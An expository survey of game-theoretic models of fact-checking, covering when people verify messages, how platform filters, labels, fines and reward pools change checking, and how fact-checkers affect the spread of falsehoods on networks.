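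When a message contradicts a person's leaning, her confidence in it falls to 60 percent. She then searches for about ten minutes and finds the answer 62.5 percent of the time. A message that agrees with her leaning raises her confidence to 91 percent, and even the first minute of searching isn't worthwhile. The truth ends up with 2.7 times as many believers as the rumour.

None of these calculations includes how often people meet. A person needs to know how likely a message is to be true, which depends on the proportions of truth and rumour in circulation, not on the number of messages. If everyone has twice as many meetings, both opinions spread further and their ratio stays the same. In the example, if half the population initially holds an opinion, doubling the number of meetings raises that share to three-quarters. The rumour's believers increase from 14 to 20 percent of the population,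 and the truth's from 36 to 55 percent. The result could fail if talking leaves people less time to check, as Merlino and colleagues acknowledge. More communication would then make the rumour spread further relative to the truth.

Free-riding also works differently in this model. In the star, a person who gains a contact who checks can stop checking. Here she cannot tell whether her contact checked or simply repeated a prejudice, so she can only go by how reliable messages are in general. When other people check more, a message she agrees with is more likely to be true, so she has less reason to check it. But a message she disagrees with is more likely to come from somebody who found out that her side is wrong, so she has more reason to check it. Other people's checks are substitutes for her own in the first case and complements in the second, so checking here is not an ordinary public good.

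A person with more like-minded contacts hears more messages she agrees with, which she checks less. But these messages also become less convincing, since like-minded people would probably say the same thing whether or not it was true. Contradictory messages become more convincing for the same reason. Both changes can lead her to check more.

| Meetings with like-minded people | Her confidence after a message she agrees with | Believers in the truth for each believer in the rumour |
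|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 2.7 |
| 70% | 87% | 2.0 |
| 80% | 85% | 1.7 |
| 85% | 85% | 1.7 |

When up to 80 percent of their contacts are like-minded, people do not check messages they agree with, so only the harmful effect operates. Above 80 percent they begin to check them, and for this kind of search the two effects cancel out exactly. Results differ for other kinds of search. If checking takes little effort and people have reached a fixed limit on how successfully they can check contradictory messages, more like-minded contacts can even help the truth. Whether echo chambers favour rumours therefore depends on how quickly extra effort stops improving the results of checking, which is difficult to observe outside a model.

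A short burst of true messages, such as an information campaign, has no lasting effect on the ratio unless it changes people's reasons to check. This conclusion applies least well to published fact-checks. Merlino and colleagues note that the rumour would always die out if people could prove what they had learned. For readers who trust the water company, a link to its notice is close to proof. The model better fits word of mouth and people who make up their minds early and ignore later corrections.

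### When false messages lead people to the truth

In *Optimal verification of (mis)information in networks*, Merlino and Tabasso (2026) change the model so that a recipient who doesn't check a contradictory message ignores it and remains unaware of the question, instead of adopting the opposite opinion. A share of the population checks every message and always learns the truth. A planner chooses that share, subject to a budget, to maximize the number of people who know the truth.

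False messages can then be useful, because a checker who receives one learns the truth and passes it on, which she could not have done had she heard nothing. Their example is the early years of HIV, when few people discussed how the virus spread. Even a false message could have made someone aware of the question and led her to find the answer.

More checking helps the truth spread because fewer people ignore true messages, but it also hinders it because fewer false messages circulate to alert the checkers. The next table shows the steady state when 30 percent of people lean towards the truth and each person with an opinion tells an average of two others before leaving.

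| Share who check | Believe the false message | Know the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 5.2% |
| 20% | 6% | 7.2% |
| 25% | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| 29% | 0% | less than 1% |
| 39% | 0% | 7.3% |
| 60% | 0% | 22% |
| 100% | 0% | 50% |

At 29 percent, the checkers have eliminated the false message, but half the population still ignores the true one, which barely survives on its own. A planner whose budget allows between 20 and about 39 percent does best to stop at 20 and let some false messages circulate. With a smaller or larger budget, she should spend all of it.

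The result requires several conditions.

- Enough people ignore unchecked messages that contradict their leaning. If they all respond by spreading their own side's message, as in the earlier model, more checking always helps the truth.
- Communication is limited. Let *x* be the share of people who lean towards the truth and *m* the average number of others to whom each person with an opinion communicates it. Merlino and Tabasso's proof implies that *m* must lie between 1/(1 − *x*) and 2 + √(2 − 1/(1 − *x*)), which is possible only if *x* is below one half. In the example, the range is from 1.4 to 2.8.
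- The budget is large enough to pass the first peak in the number of people who know the truth, but too small to do better by eliminating the false message.
- Believing the false message is not much worse than knowing nothing.

Like-minded contacts can strengthen the effect, because false messages then circulate mainly among people willing to accept them and are harder to eliminate. When there is little checking, such contacts also help true messages spread, since fewer of them go to people who ignore them.

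The assumption that a checker always learns the truth is crucial, but many checks can refute a claim without revealing the truth. When a question has only two possible answers, ruling out one establishes the other, so someone who learns that water is not unsafe knows that it is safe. But someone who learns that mosquitoes do not spread HIV has not learned what does. Merlino and Tabasso similarly note that when several falsehoods circulate, people who reject one without checking it do not necessarily know the truth.

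Suppose instead that checkers always recognise a false message but learn the truth from it only half the time. In the example, the number of people who know the truth still peaks when about 20 percent check, but the peak falls from 7.2 to 4.8 percent of the population. The range of budgets that the planner should not fully spend shrinks to between 20 and 35 percent. If checkers never learn the truth from a false message, the effect disappears, because false messages no longer help to spread the truth. The truth then dies out unless more than 29 percent of people check, and above that level each additional checker increases the number of people who know it.

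A check can also be inconclusive. If half the people who try to check can never reach an answer, and behave as if they had not tried, then 40 percent trying has the same effect as 20 percent succeeding. The planner may still want to tolerate some false messages, but only when twice as many people try to check as would be needed if every check succeeded.

The harm from believing a falsehood can matter as much as the accuracy of checks. With a budget for 30 percent verification, stopping at 20 percent leaves an extra 6.2 percent of the population knowing the truth and an extra 6 percent believing the falsehood. With a budget for 35 percent, the extra share who know the truth falls to 2.7 percent, while the extra share who believe the falsehood remains 6 percent. Stopping early may be acceptable if the believers merely do what they would have done anyway. Merlino and Tabasso give a counterexample,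 the rumour that drinking methanol or bleach protects against COVID-19, and say the planner should eliminate that false message if she can.

If the planner can choose who checks, she may even pay for checking by people who lean towards the truth. These people would never believe the false message, but without checking they would ignore it and learn nothing. If they check it, they learn the truth and pass it on. People who decide for themselves whether to learn how to check would have less reason to do so once the false message has disappeared. In the example, being a checker raises a person's chance of knowing the truth by 17 percentage points when 20 percent of people check, but by only 9 points when 39 percent do. A planner who relies on subsidies would therefore have to pay each checker more to keep the false message out.

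## Models in which checking changes how much false content circulates

A user who finds that a post is false can help others even if she tells nobody, because she doesn't pass it on and they come across fewer false posts. *Misinformation in Social Media* (Cisternas and Vásquez 2022, revised 2024) models a platform where this is the only way one user's check helps another. Every post is different, and users never see who checked what. They all draw from the same pool of posts, and prevalence, the share of that pool that is false, affects everyone's reasons to check.

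### Share, check or ignore

Someone who sees a post gains *b* from sharing it if it is true and loses *ℓ* if it is false. She can first find out for certain whether it is true, which lowers her payoff by *t*. With prevalence *ψ*, her three options have the following average payoffs.

| Option | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Share without checking | (1 − *ψ*)*b* − *ψℓ* |
| Check, and share only if true | (1 − *ψ*)*b* − *t* |
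| Ignore the post | 0 |

Checking is better than ignoring if (1 − *ψ*)*b* > *t*, or equivalently if prevalence *ψ* is below 1 − *t*/*b*. Checking is better than sharing unchecked if *ψℓ* > *t*, or equivalently if her loss *ℓ* from sharing a falsehood is above *t*/*ψ*.

If *b* is 1 and *t* is 0.2, nobody checks when more than 80 percent of posts are false. When 10 percent are false, the users who check are those who would lose more than 2 by sharing a falsehood. This threshold falls to 0.5 when 40 percent are false.

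In the model, *b* and *t* are the same for everyone, but *ℓ* differs between users, as it would between a journalist and an anonymous account. For the examples below, suppose the share of users whose loss is less than *ℓ* is *ℓ*/(1 + *ℓ*). Half of users then lose less than 1, and a tenth lose more than 9.

| Prevalence | Share unchecked | Check | Ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 33% | 0% |
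| 40% | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| 90% | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Checking becomes more common as the prevalence of false content rises, but stops above 80 percent. At 90 percent, only one check in ten would find something worth sharing, so the average benefit of a check would be 0.1, which is less than the 0.2 deducted for checking.

Checking can also stop when false content is rare. If no user would lose more than 5 by sharing a falsehood, nobody checks when less than 4 percent of content is false.

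### How other people's checks change the decision

Each post in the model circulates for one round, and for a second if somebody shares it. Suppose that half of all new posts are false, and that a third of users share without checking while the rest check first. Out of 100 new posts, the users who don't check pass on 33, of which 17 are false, and those who check pass on another 33, all true. In the next round these join 100 new posts, making a pool of 167, of which 67 are false, so the prevalence of false posts is 40 percent. At that prevalence, a third of users prefer to share unchecked and the rest prefer to check, so this is an equilibrium.

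In general, if *π* is the false share of new posts, *u* the share of users who share unchecked and *v* the share who check,

*ψ* = *π*(1 + *u*) / [1 + *u* + (1 − *π*)*v*].

If nobody else checked, the prevalence of false content in the example would be 50 percent, and 71 percent of users would want to check. Because others do check, false content is less common and some people with little to lose share without checking. Only 67 percent of users therefore check, so checks are strategic substitutes here.

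When falsehoods are much more common, checks can become complements. If 85 percent of new posts are false, for example, there are three equilibria. In one, nobody checks, so prevalence is also 85 percent, which is above the 80 percent limit, and nobody has a reason to start. But if enough people check, prevalence falls below 80 percent and users who used to ignore posts find it worthwhile to check them.

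| Equilibrium | Share unchecked | Check | Ignore | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 15% | 0% | 85% | 85% |
| Middle | 20% | 50% | 30% | 80% |
| High checking | 21% | 79% | 0% | 77% |

Cisternas and Vásquez prove that this happens whenever the false share of new posts is between 1 − *t*/*b* and a somewhat higher limit, which is 87 percent in the example. Below that range only the high-checking equilibrium exists, and above it nobody checks.

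The range is narrow, and when checks cost little, it lies at levels of falsehood that few platforms are likely to reach. For the range to start at 10 percent falsehood, a check would have to cost nine-tenths of what a user gains by sharing something true, and the range would then end below 19 percent.

Complementarity also depends on users having similar benefits from sharing. Checking then becomes worthwhile for all of them at the same prevalence, so a small improvement in the pool can bring in many new checkers at once. Cisternas and Vásquez found a single equilibrium in a numerical example where benefits varied smoothly. All three equilibria returned when they added a cluster of users with identical benefits.

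### Why there is too little checking

When a user decides whether to check, she ignores the effect on whoever sees the post next. With half of new posts false, the average payoff per post is 0.44. If everyone checked, the prevalence of false posts would fall from 40 to 33 percent and the average payoff would rise to 0.47, even though some users would pay 0.2 to avoid a loss close to zero. A subsidy could get everyone to check, but in this example it would have to cover the whole cost of checking.

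Cisternas and Vásquez show that users check too little in every high-checking equilibrium, and that a planner would want some checking even when slightly too much false content is produced for such an equilibrium to exist. In the example, it is best for nobody to check once about 88.5 percent of new posts are false. Above 89 percent, the prevalence of false posts would stay over 80 percent even if every user checked, so the burden of each check would outweigh its benefit. These comparisons use the payoff per post and don't account for the fact that checking reduces the number of posts by stopping false ones.

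So far, the false share of new posts has been fixed. In the full model, producers of false posts earn more when more users share posts without checking them, so they produce more. If this model has several equilibria, users are best off in the one where the most false posts are produced. Suppose the false share of new posts is always 64 percentage points higher than the percentage of users who share without checking.

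| Equilibrium | New posts that are false | Prevalence | Average payoff per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 82% | 82% | 0.017 |
| Middle | 84% | 80% | 0.021 |
| High checking | 85% | 77% | 0.053 |

False production is highest in the high-checking equilibrium because the content in circulation there is more reliable, which encourages users to share without checking. Users are still better off in that equilibrium, because checking removes more falsehoods than the extra production adds. When there is only one equilibrium, an increase in false production makes users worse off.

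This result depends on counting only what people gain and lose by sharing. For every 100 new posts, users see about 97 false posts and 21 true ones in the no-checking equilibrium, compared with 102 false and 31 true in the high-checking one. If just reading a false post does enough harm, the high-checking equilibrium could be worse.

### Cheaper checks, filters and labels

The next table applies three policies to the example in which half of new posts are false, assuming that producers do not react.

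| Policy | Prevalence | Share unchecked | Check | Average payoff per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 33% | 67% | 0.44 |
| A check costs 0.1 instead of 0.2 | 38% | 21% | 79% | 0.53 |
| A filter removes half of the false new posts | 26% | 43% | 57% | 0.59 |
| The platform labels every post that a user has found to be true | 50% of unlabelled posts | 29% | 71% | 0.33 for unlabelled posts |

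Lowering the cost of checking reduces the prevalence of false content here, but raises it in the middle equilibrium. When 85 percent of new posts are false, lowering the cost from 0.2 to 0.18 reduces the share of users who check from 50 to 29 percent and raises prevalence from 80 to 82 percent. In this equilibrium, users must be indifferent between checking and ignoring. If the cost of checking falls, they stay indifferent only if checking also becomes less rewarding, which requires a higher prevalence of false content and therefore fewer people checking.

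Users probably would not stay in the middle equilibrium for long. If slightly more of them checked, prevalence would drop below the limit and everyone who had been ignoring posts would want to check. If slightly fewer did, nobody would want to check. A larger cost reduction also removes the problem, because only the high-checking equilibrium remains once a check costs less than 0.15.

A similar effect can last longer in Danenberg and Fudenberg (2024), *Endogenous Attention and the Spread of False News (Extended Cut)*, where users decide how much attention to pay to a story before sharing it, and very interesting stories are more likely to be false. The proportion of true stories on a platform can settle at the level where users are indifferent between sharing and ignoring the very interesting ones. If the proportion rises above that level, users share more of these stories, which lowers it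 again. If it falls below, they stop sharing them, and newly written stories raise it. When paying attention takes less effort, this level is lower.

Making checking easier may also have no effect on the people who spread falsehoods. Cisternas and Vásquez (2023), in an earlier version of *Misinformation in Social Media*, suggested that younger users who had been too cautious to share might start checking, while older users went on sharing unchecked. Only producers determined the prevalence of false content in that version, so it could stay the same. In the revised model, the new checkers lower prevalence by adding true posts to the pool. In *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification*, easier checking can also lead a speaker to disclose less, while letting readers share results can lead the speaker to disclose more because readers then check less.

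Filters make users less careful. In the example, a user who sees a false post that got past the filter has a 43 percent chance of sharing it, up from 33 percent. The prevalence of false posts still falls, because users become less careful only if the posts they see have become more reliable. In the middle equilibrium, however, fewer people check and prevalence stays the same. These results assume that the filter never removes true posts.

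A filter can also lead people to check when nobody did before. If 95 percent of new posts are false, nobody checks. If a filter removes four-fifths of the false ones, 79 percent of the remaining new posts are false, which is just low enough to make checking worthwhile.

Cisternas and Vásquez had warned in *Breaking Down the Market for Misinformation* (2022), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, that imperfect filters could raise the prevalence of misinformation. Their conclusion may have changed partly because the definition of prevalence did. The 2023 version defined it as the false share of the posts that producers send to the platform. In the revised model, that share can still rise if unchecked sharing is sensitive enough, but the false share of what users see does not.

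Flagging false stories without removing them carries more risk, according to Danenberg and Fudenberg. If nine in ten false stories look plausible and users catch 72 percent of these by paying attention, about 25 percent of all false stories slip through. If fact-checkers flag enough false stories that only six in ten still look plausible, users gain less from paying attention. In their model, if false stories remain as prevalent as before, users would then catch only 48 percent of the plausible ones, and 31 percent of all false stories would slip through. Flagging enough that fewer than two in ten look plausible would cut that share to 15 percent. A platform that can check only a small share of stories may therefore do better to check none.

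Labelling verified truths takes true posts out of the unlabelled pool, so a larger share of the remaining posts is false. In the example, that share rises from 40 to 50 percent, which leads more users to check and fewer to share unchecked. Across all posts, labelled and unlabelled, the false share falls slightly, to 39 percent. If users also gain 1 by sharing a labelled post, the average payoff over all posts rises from 0.44 to 0.48. Cisternas and Vásquez caution against treating the lower payoff from unlabelled posts as an argument against labels.

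If the platform labels every post verified as true, one user's checks no longer affect the quality of the posts that others are unsure about. The share of false posts among those without labels is the same as among new posts, however many people check. The complementarity disappears, and only one equilibrium remains. Labelling false posts has no effect in this model, because every post is unique and users who identify a false one don't share it. Such labels would clearly be useful on a real platform, where copies of the same claim circulate.

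### When neighbours' checks reinforce each other

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, assume complementarity from the start. They study how errors in AI-generated content spread through a social network and then return to AI systems as training data. Each person chooses how much effort to put into checking, and her effort is more productive when her contacts check too. Her best choice is

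effort = *e* + *k* × average effort of her contacts,

where *e* is what she would do if her contacts did nothing and *k* measures how strongly their checking reinforces hers. The average gives more weight to the contacts she pays more attention to. If *e* is 10 minutes and *k* is one half, everyone checks for 20 minutes. As long as *k* is below 1, this is the only equilibrium, so the model has no counterpart to a platform stuck with no checking.

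Bos and Bosi assume that each person gives the same total attention to her contacts and that *e* and *k* are the same for everyone. Everyone therefore makes the same effort to check, which contradicts their statement that people in more central positions check more.

More AI content, or more errors in it, reduces *e*. Bos and Bosi assume this on the grounds that such content makes checking slower or less reliably rewarded. If *e* falls from 10 minutes to 8, everyone's effort falls from 20 to 16, because each person also responds to the others' doing less. Less checking then lets more errors survive. Errors die out in the long run only if

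(1 − *δ*) × [*α*(1 − *μ*) + *μ*(1 − *κ*)] < 1,

where

- *δ* is the share of errors that checking and forgetting remove in each round;
- *α* is how much people amplify errors as they pass them on;
- *μ* is the share of information that comes from AI;
- *κ* is the share of AI errors that a regulator's filter removes.

Suppose *α* is 1.5 and *μ* is 40 percent. If people remove 10 percent of errors in each round, the filter must remove at least 47 percent of AI errors to keep the system stable. If people remove 20 percent, the filter needs to remove only 12.5 percent.

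Bos and Bosi conclude that filtering and checking are complements, because filtering raises the returns to checking. This would follow if the filter reduced the errors that make checking harder, but the equation for a person's payoff does not include the filter. In the stability condition the two are substitutes, since more checking reduces the filtering needed. In Cisternas and Vásquez's model, filters usually replace users' checks but sometimes make them worthwhile.

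### What evidence could tell the two assumptions apart

People might check more when their contacts do simply because friends resemble each other and see similar posts. Showing that contacts influence one another's checking would require an experiment that varies the contacts' checking and the prevalence of falsehoods separately.

An experiment could tell one group of participants that their contacts check a lot and another that their contacts check little, while telling both that the same share of posts is false. In Cisternas and Vásquez's main model, this information would not change how much participants check, because other people's checks matter only through their effect on the prevalence of false content. Bos and Bosi's assumption implies that the first group will check more. For a fair test, the contacts' checks would have to help participants without settling whether a claim is true,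 for instance by pointing to good sources. If the checks settled the claim, participants could free-ride on them.

The experimenter could then hold the contacts' behaviour fixed and raise the share of false posts. Cisternas and Vásquez predict that checking will increase at first, then collapse once too few posts are worth sharing. If Bos and Bosi's measure of AI errors stands for the share of false posts, their model predicts that checking will decline throughout. The experimenter must keep the difficulty of each check constant, because both models predict less checking when it becomes harder. Laboratory tests of peer and platform checking can vary some of these conditions.

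Danenberg and Fudenberg find that chance events early in a platform's life can lead to very different long-run shares of true stories, even with identical users and rules. This makes comparisons of real platforms less informative, because a platform with little checking and many falsehoods may differ from one with fewer falsehoods only in its history.

On Liberty Street Economics, Cisternas and Vásquez write that to judge policies they would need data on how the benefits and losses from sharing vary across users, how strongly checking responds to the prevalence of false content, and how far filters replace users' own checks. The variation in benefits matters most for complementarity, because their model has several equilibria only when many users gain about the same amount from sharing true content.

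## Models of rewarding checkers and punishing those who do not check

When too few people check, a platform or a government can pay those who do or penalise those who don't. Either way, somebody has to find out who checked, and somebody has to pay for the rewards or punishments. Most game theory research on who pays uses general public goods games, but much of it applies to fact-checking.

### Free-riders and spreaders

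Many free-riders are also spreaders, meaning people who pass on something false. But a free-rider may read a rumour without checking it or passing it on, and someone who does check may get the answer wrong and spread a falsehood in good faith.

Game theorists often use "defectors" both for people who share news without checking it and for people who share false news. Ehsanfar and Mansouri apply the word to the first group, even if the news is true. In Jones, Pauls and Fu (2022), *Spatial Games of Fake News*, defectors share a false story, and nobody in the model decides whether to check. A finding that punishing defectors works may therefore apply to only one of these groups.

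A platform cannot see whether a user rang the water company before she posted. It can see what she posted, but it learns that the post was false only if somebody else checks. Suppose that 20 percent of the items she might share are false, that others catch half of the falsehoods she shares, and that a check costs her 1. If she never checks, she pays a fine on one item in ten. The fine must therefore exceed 10, or ten times the cost of a check, before it makes checking worthwhile by itself. In general,

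fine > cost of a check / (share of items that are false × chance that others catch a falsehood).

| Items that are false | Falsehoods that others catch | Fine must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 10 |
| 20% | 10% | 50 |
| 2% | 50% | 100 |
| 2% | 10% | 500 |

A smaller fine is enough for people who already dislike spreading falsehoods. In the first row, a user who would lose 3 by sharing a false item, perhaps through embarrassment, starts checking once the fine exceeds 4. But a fine can also make people stop sharing altogether. A user who gains only 1 from each true item, and nothing from a false one, would stop once the fine passed 8. She would never start checking, because a check costs 1 and finds a true item only 80 percent of the time, for an expected gain of 0.8.

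The chance of getting caught also depends on how many other people check. If one randomly chosen user sees each post and reports it if she checks it and finds it false, that chance equals the share of users who check. With a fine of 20 and one item in five false, checking is then worthwhile only if more than a quarter of users already check. If nobody checks, nobody gets caught and the fine has no effect. Checks are therefore strategic complements here, even if they would otherwise be substitutes.

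A fine for not checking would avoid this problem. If a platform could audit one shared item in ten and tell whether the user had checked it, a fine above 10 would be enough however rare falsehoods were. But it is hard to tell whether a user has checked an item, because a platform can easily record that the user opened a source but the user may not have read it.

Rewards are easier to administer than punishments because checkers want to show their evidence. But a bounty that pays only for finding falsehoods must also cover the cost of checks that find none. If one item in five is false and a check costs 1, the bounty must exceed 5.

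### A reward pool for volunteers

Ehsanfar and Mansouri study a reward for people who validate news. Their numerical example has 100 ordinary users, and validating costs each volunteer 0.5. If fewer than six people volunteer, fake news dominates and all 100 users lose 0.9. If at least six do, the volunteers split a reward pool equally. Every user pays a fixed subscription to fund the pool, which comes to 0.05 each for a pool of 5.

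Without the pool, nobody volunteers. One person's effort matters only if exactly five others volunteer, and the chance of that is never more than about 18 percent. Volunteering is therefore worth at most 0.9 × 0.18, or about 0.16, which is much less than 0.5.

With a pool of 5, let *x* be the probability that each user volunteers. The equations then simplify to

advantage of volunteering = (0.05/*x*) × *A* + 0.85 × *B* − 0.5,

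where *A* is the chance that at least six of the 100 users volunteer and *B* is the chance that exactly five of the other 99 do. The first term is a volunteer's average reward. The second is the value of being the sixth volunteer, which saves her the loss of 0.9 but makes the subscription of 0.05 payable.

| Users who volunteer | Chance that at least six do | Advantage of volunteering |
|---|---|---|
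| 2% | 2% | −0.43 |
| 4.7% | 33% | 0 |
| 7% | 71% | +0.12 |
| 10% | 94% | 0 |
| 15% | over 99% | −0.17 |

The equilibrium at 10 percent is stable. If more people volunteer, each one's share of the pool falls below the cost of volunteering and some stop. If slightly fewer do, the shares grow and others join. At this point there are nearly always enough volunteers, so people volunteer almost entirely for the money, and they keep joining until an average share is worth about 0.5. A pool of 5 therefore supports about ten volunteers:

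stable share of volunteers ≈ pool / (cost of volunteering × number of users).

A pool of 8 raises the share to 16 percent. Doubling the loss from failure raises the share only from 10 percent to just under 11, because each person knows her own effort will probably not decide the outcome.

The equilibrium at 4.7 percent is unstable. On average, fewer than five people volunteer, and two times out of three there are too few for anyone to receive a reward. If participation falls a little further, volunteering is no longer worthwhile and everyone stops. If it rises a little, more people join until the share reaches 10 percent. A platform that starts with no volunteers therefore needs more than the promise of a pool. For example, it could guarantee payment to the first few volunteers.

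Ehsanfar and Mansouri write that this lower equilibrium falls when success requires more volunteers, but their equations imply that it rises. Requiring seven volunteers instead of six raises it from 4.7 to about 6.4 percent. If eight are required, a pool of 5 can no longer support any volunteering.

The pool is also an expensive way to get six checks. It attracts ten volunteers on average, but their number varies, so it still falls short 6 percent of the time. Hiring six people at 0.5 each, if that were possible, would cost 3 and guarantee all six checks.

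The model also has about eight potential fake-news agents, who can publish at a cost of 0.1 each. Ordinary users cannot punish them, but the reward pool makes fake news less likely to succeed and therefore less attractive to publish. The most the agents can gain from taking part is about four times as large when 4 percent of ordinary users volunteer as when 10 percent do.

All these results assume that everyone subscribes. A user who cancelled would save 0.05. Her cancellation would shrink the pool by 1 percent and lower the chance of success by about 0.4 percentage points, a loss to her of only 0.003. She would do better to cancel and let others pay the volunteers, so a voluntary subscription brings back the free-rider problem that the pool was meant to solve.

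### Punishing people who share a false story

Jones, Pauls and Fu model punishment by other users. Two stories circulate, one true and one false, and each person shares one of them. A fixed share of the population consists of fact-checkers, who support people sharing the truth and publicly correct people sharing the falsehood. The published version, Jones, Pauls and Fu (2024), *Containing misinformation*, calls them "sanctioners". In each encounter a person receives one of these payoffs:

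| | Meets someone sharing the truth | Meets someone sharing the falsehood | Meets a fact-checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the truth | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shares the falsehood | 0 | 2 | −4 |

The false story brings greater rewards among its own supporters because sensational stories attract more likes and reposts. People tend to copy whoever is doing well, so whichever story brings greater rewards gains supporters.

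In a population where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, let *p* be the share of fact-checkers, and let the rest divide equally between the two stories. The average payoff is (1 − *p*)/2 + *p* = (1 + *p*)/2 for sharing the truth and (1 − *p*) − 4*p* = 1 − 5*p* for sharing the falsehood. The truth has the higher payoff if *p* is above 1/11, about 9 percent. More people then share the truth, which raises its payoff further, until almost nobody shares the falsehood.

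If the penalty is *g* instead of 4, the same calculation gives a threshold of 1/(3 + 2*g*). Doubling the penalty to 8 lowers the threshold from 9 to about 5 percent. With no penalty, the truth would still win if a third of people were fact-checkers, because they also reward those who share it. In the mixed population, the threshold also depends on how many non-checkers initially share the falsehood. The truth wins without any fact-checkers if fewer than a third of non-checkers do, but if nine in ten do, about 25 percent of people must be fact-checkers.

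When people on a network meet only their neighbours, the truth needs more help to spread. Jones and colleagues simulated three networks. They placed fact-checkers at random and started with equal numbers of people sharing each story.

| Network | Share of fact-checkers above which the truth usually wins |
|---|---|
| Everyone can meet everyone | 9% |
| Small-world network (mostly local links, with a few shortcuts) | 20% |
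| Square grid | 23.5% |
| Part of Twitter's follower network | 27.5% |

The falsehood survives in echo chambers. Random placement leaves some neighbourhoods without any fact-checkers, and people there earn 2 from each like-minded neighbour. Those on the edge may switch to the truth, but they soon switch back under the influence of successful neighbours further inside. In the longest simulations, such clusters formed in fewer than 100 rounds and lasted for more than a million. Echo chambers of one kind or the other appeared on the grid when fact-checkers made up between about 15 and 50 percent of the population. Preliminary results in the 2022 version suggest that they do not form on random networks, where a person's contacts rarely know one another.

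*Spatial Games of Fake News* also reports that carefully placed fact-checkers can be as effective as five times as many placed at random. On the Twitter network, placing fact-checkers in the best-connected positions breaks the rest of the network into isolated people and pairs, even when fact-checkers are less than 5 percent of users. Neither the falsehood nor the truth can then spread, so each has about an even chance of ending up ahead. Random placement reaches even odds at 27.5 percent, which probably explains the fivefold comparison. Adding more fact-checkers at random beyond that point improves the truth's odds, but adding more in the best-connected positions does not. Jones and colleagues suggest that well-placed fact-checkers should also pass on true stories.

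The fact-checkers in these simulations never make mistakes. When the 2022 version allows errors, fact-checkers who are right less than half the time always help the falsehood.

These models do not explain where fact-checkers come from. Their number is fixed, they never change their behaviour, and their payoff is zero whatever they do. Jones and colleagues justify this by describing them as highly motivated people or as bots. If fact-checkers instead earned what truth-sharers earn, minus something for each correction, they would do worse than truth-sharers wherever falsehoods circulated. In a mixed population of people who copy success, fact-checkers would gradually disappear, and the threshold of 1/11 could not be met.

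### Who pays for punishments and rewards

A second-order free-rider contributes to the public good but leaves punishing or rewarding to others. In the group chat, she might check her own claims carefully but never confront the member who keeps forwarding rumours. If one rebuke would stop him, the others face a volunteer's dilemma over who should deliver it.

The group could punish members who refuse to punish, but that also takes effort, so somebody would have to punish those who avoided it, and so on. *Preemptive punishment and the emergence of sanctioning institutions* (2014) describes another difficulty, which arises when punishment succeeds. If everyone contributes, nobody needs punishing, so people who are willing to punish earn the same as people who aren't. The unwilling can then become more common by chance, and when a free-rider eventually appears, few people are prepared to act.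 By analogy, a community with few rumours may lose the habit of correcting them.

One answer is for members to pay into a punishment fund before they know whether anyone will free-ride. Game theorists call this pool punishment, as opposed to peer punishment, where individuals act afterwards. Members who have not paid into the fund can be identified even when everyone contributes to the public good itself, so these second-order free-riders can be punished too. *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (2012) finds that punishing them is essential on a network, and that the penalties must be heavy enough to stop them from taking over. A compulsory levy that finances a fact-checking organisation would work similarly. The disadvantage of pool punishment is that members keep paying when there is nobody to punish, whereas peer punishment then costs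 nothing.

Another possibility is to let people opt out. When free-riding is common, people who opt out for a small fixed income do better than those who stay. The remaining groups shrink, and in a small enough group each person gets back more than she contributes, so contributing becomes worthwhile again. But according to *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (2015), punishment funds rarely emerge in very large populations even when people can opt out, because second-order free-riders do better than those who contribute to the fund. In the paper's model, a similar fund for rewards can get a punishment fund started. The rewards eventually disappear, and the punishment fund survives by penalising people who don't contribute to it. Opting out protects people less from misinformation than from free-riding in an ordinary public goods game, because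 someone who leaves a platform still lives among people who act on what they read there.

Contributors can also share the burden of punishment by each punishing only some of the time, much as scrub jays take turns as sentinels. *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (2014) finds that this can sustain cooperation even when punishing costs more than the fine it imposes. Under this arrangement, contributors occasionally leave the punishing to others, which is a form of second-order free-riding.

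Rewards have their own second-order free-riders, who accept rewards for contributing but never give any. Szolnoki and Perc (2010), in *Reward and cooperation in the spatial public goods game*, simulated players on a square grid who could free-ride, contribute, or contribute and also reward other contributors. Players imitated successful neighbours. In one version, the public good returned twice what the players put in and giving rewards cost very little. The results then changed as the rewards grew, measured in units of one contribution:

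- With small rewards, everyone free-rode.
- With moderate rewards, everyone contributed and gave rewards.
- Once a player could receive more than about 0.78 in a group, contributors who gave no rewards began to spread. Free-riders then returned because they could exploit these contributors.
- Above about 0.87, free-riders disappeared again, although many of the remaining contributors gave no rewards.

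Between 0.78 and 0.87, players who give rewards drive out free-riders, contributors who don't give rewards spread among those who do, and free-riders gain by exploiting the non-rewarding contributors. A generous bonus for fact-checkers could therefore do less good than a moderate one if other fact-checkers fund it and people can collect it without paying in. A bonus from an advertiser or a charity would not cause this problem.

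Free-riders may also reward one another. Szolnoki and Perc (2015), in *Antisocial pool rewarding does not deter public cooperation*, let contributors and free-riders run equally effective reward funds, each open only to those who paid into it. In a mixed population that starts evenly divided, free-riders take over unless each contributor gets back at least as much from the public good as she puts in. On a grid, however, more effective funds help contributors, even though free-riders benefit from theirs too. Better funds lead similar players to cluster, and a cluster of contributors gets the public good as well as its rewards.

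Clustering has the opposite effect in Jones and colleagues' model, where it protects people who share falsehoods, because the payoffs differ. Free-riders surrounded by free-riders have no public good to exploit, but people who share a sensational falsehood earn twice as much from one another as people who share the truth do. Whether like-minded groups favour checking therefore depends on whether their members suffer from believing falsehoods together. Believing a false story about a celebrity does a group little harm, whereas a group that buys a useless medicine may notice its mistake.

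### When a larger fine leads to fewer inspections

Unlike in the models so far, the chance of catching a falsehood in the inspection game depends on the penalty, because inspectors work only when they expect to find something. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes a citizen who gains *g* from an offence and pays a penalty *p* if inspected. Inspecting costs *k* and earns the inspector *r* if there is an offence. In equilibrium, the chance of an offence is *k*/*r* and the chance of an inspection is *g*/*p*, so a higher penalty reduces inspections but not offences.

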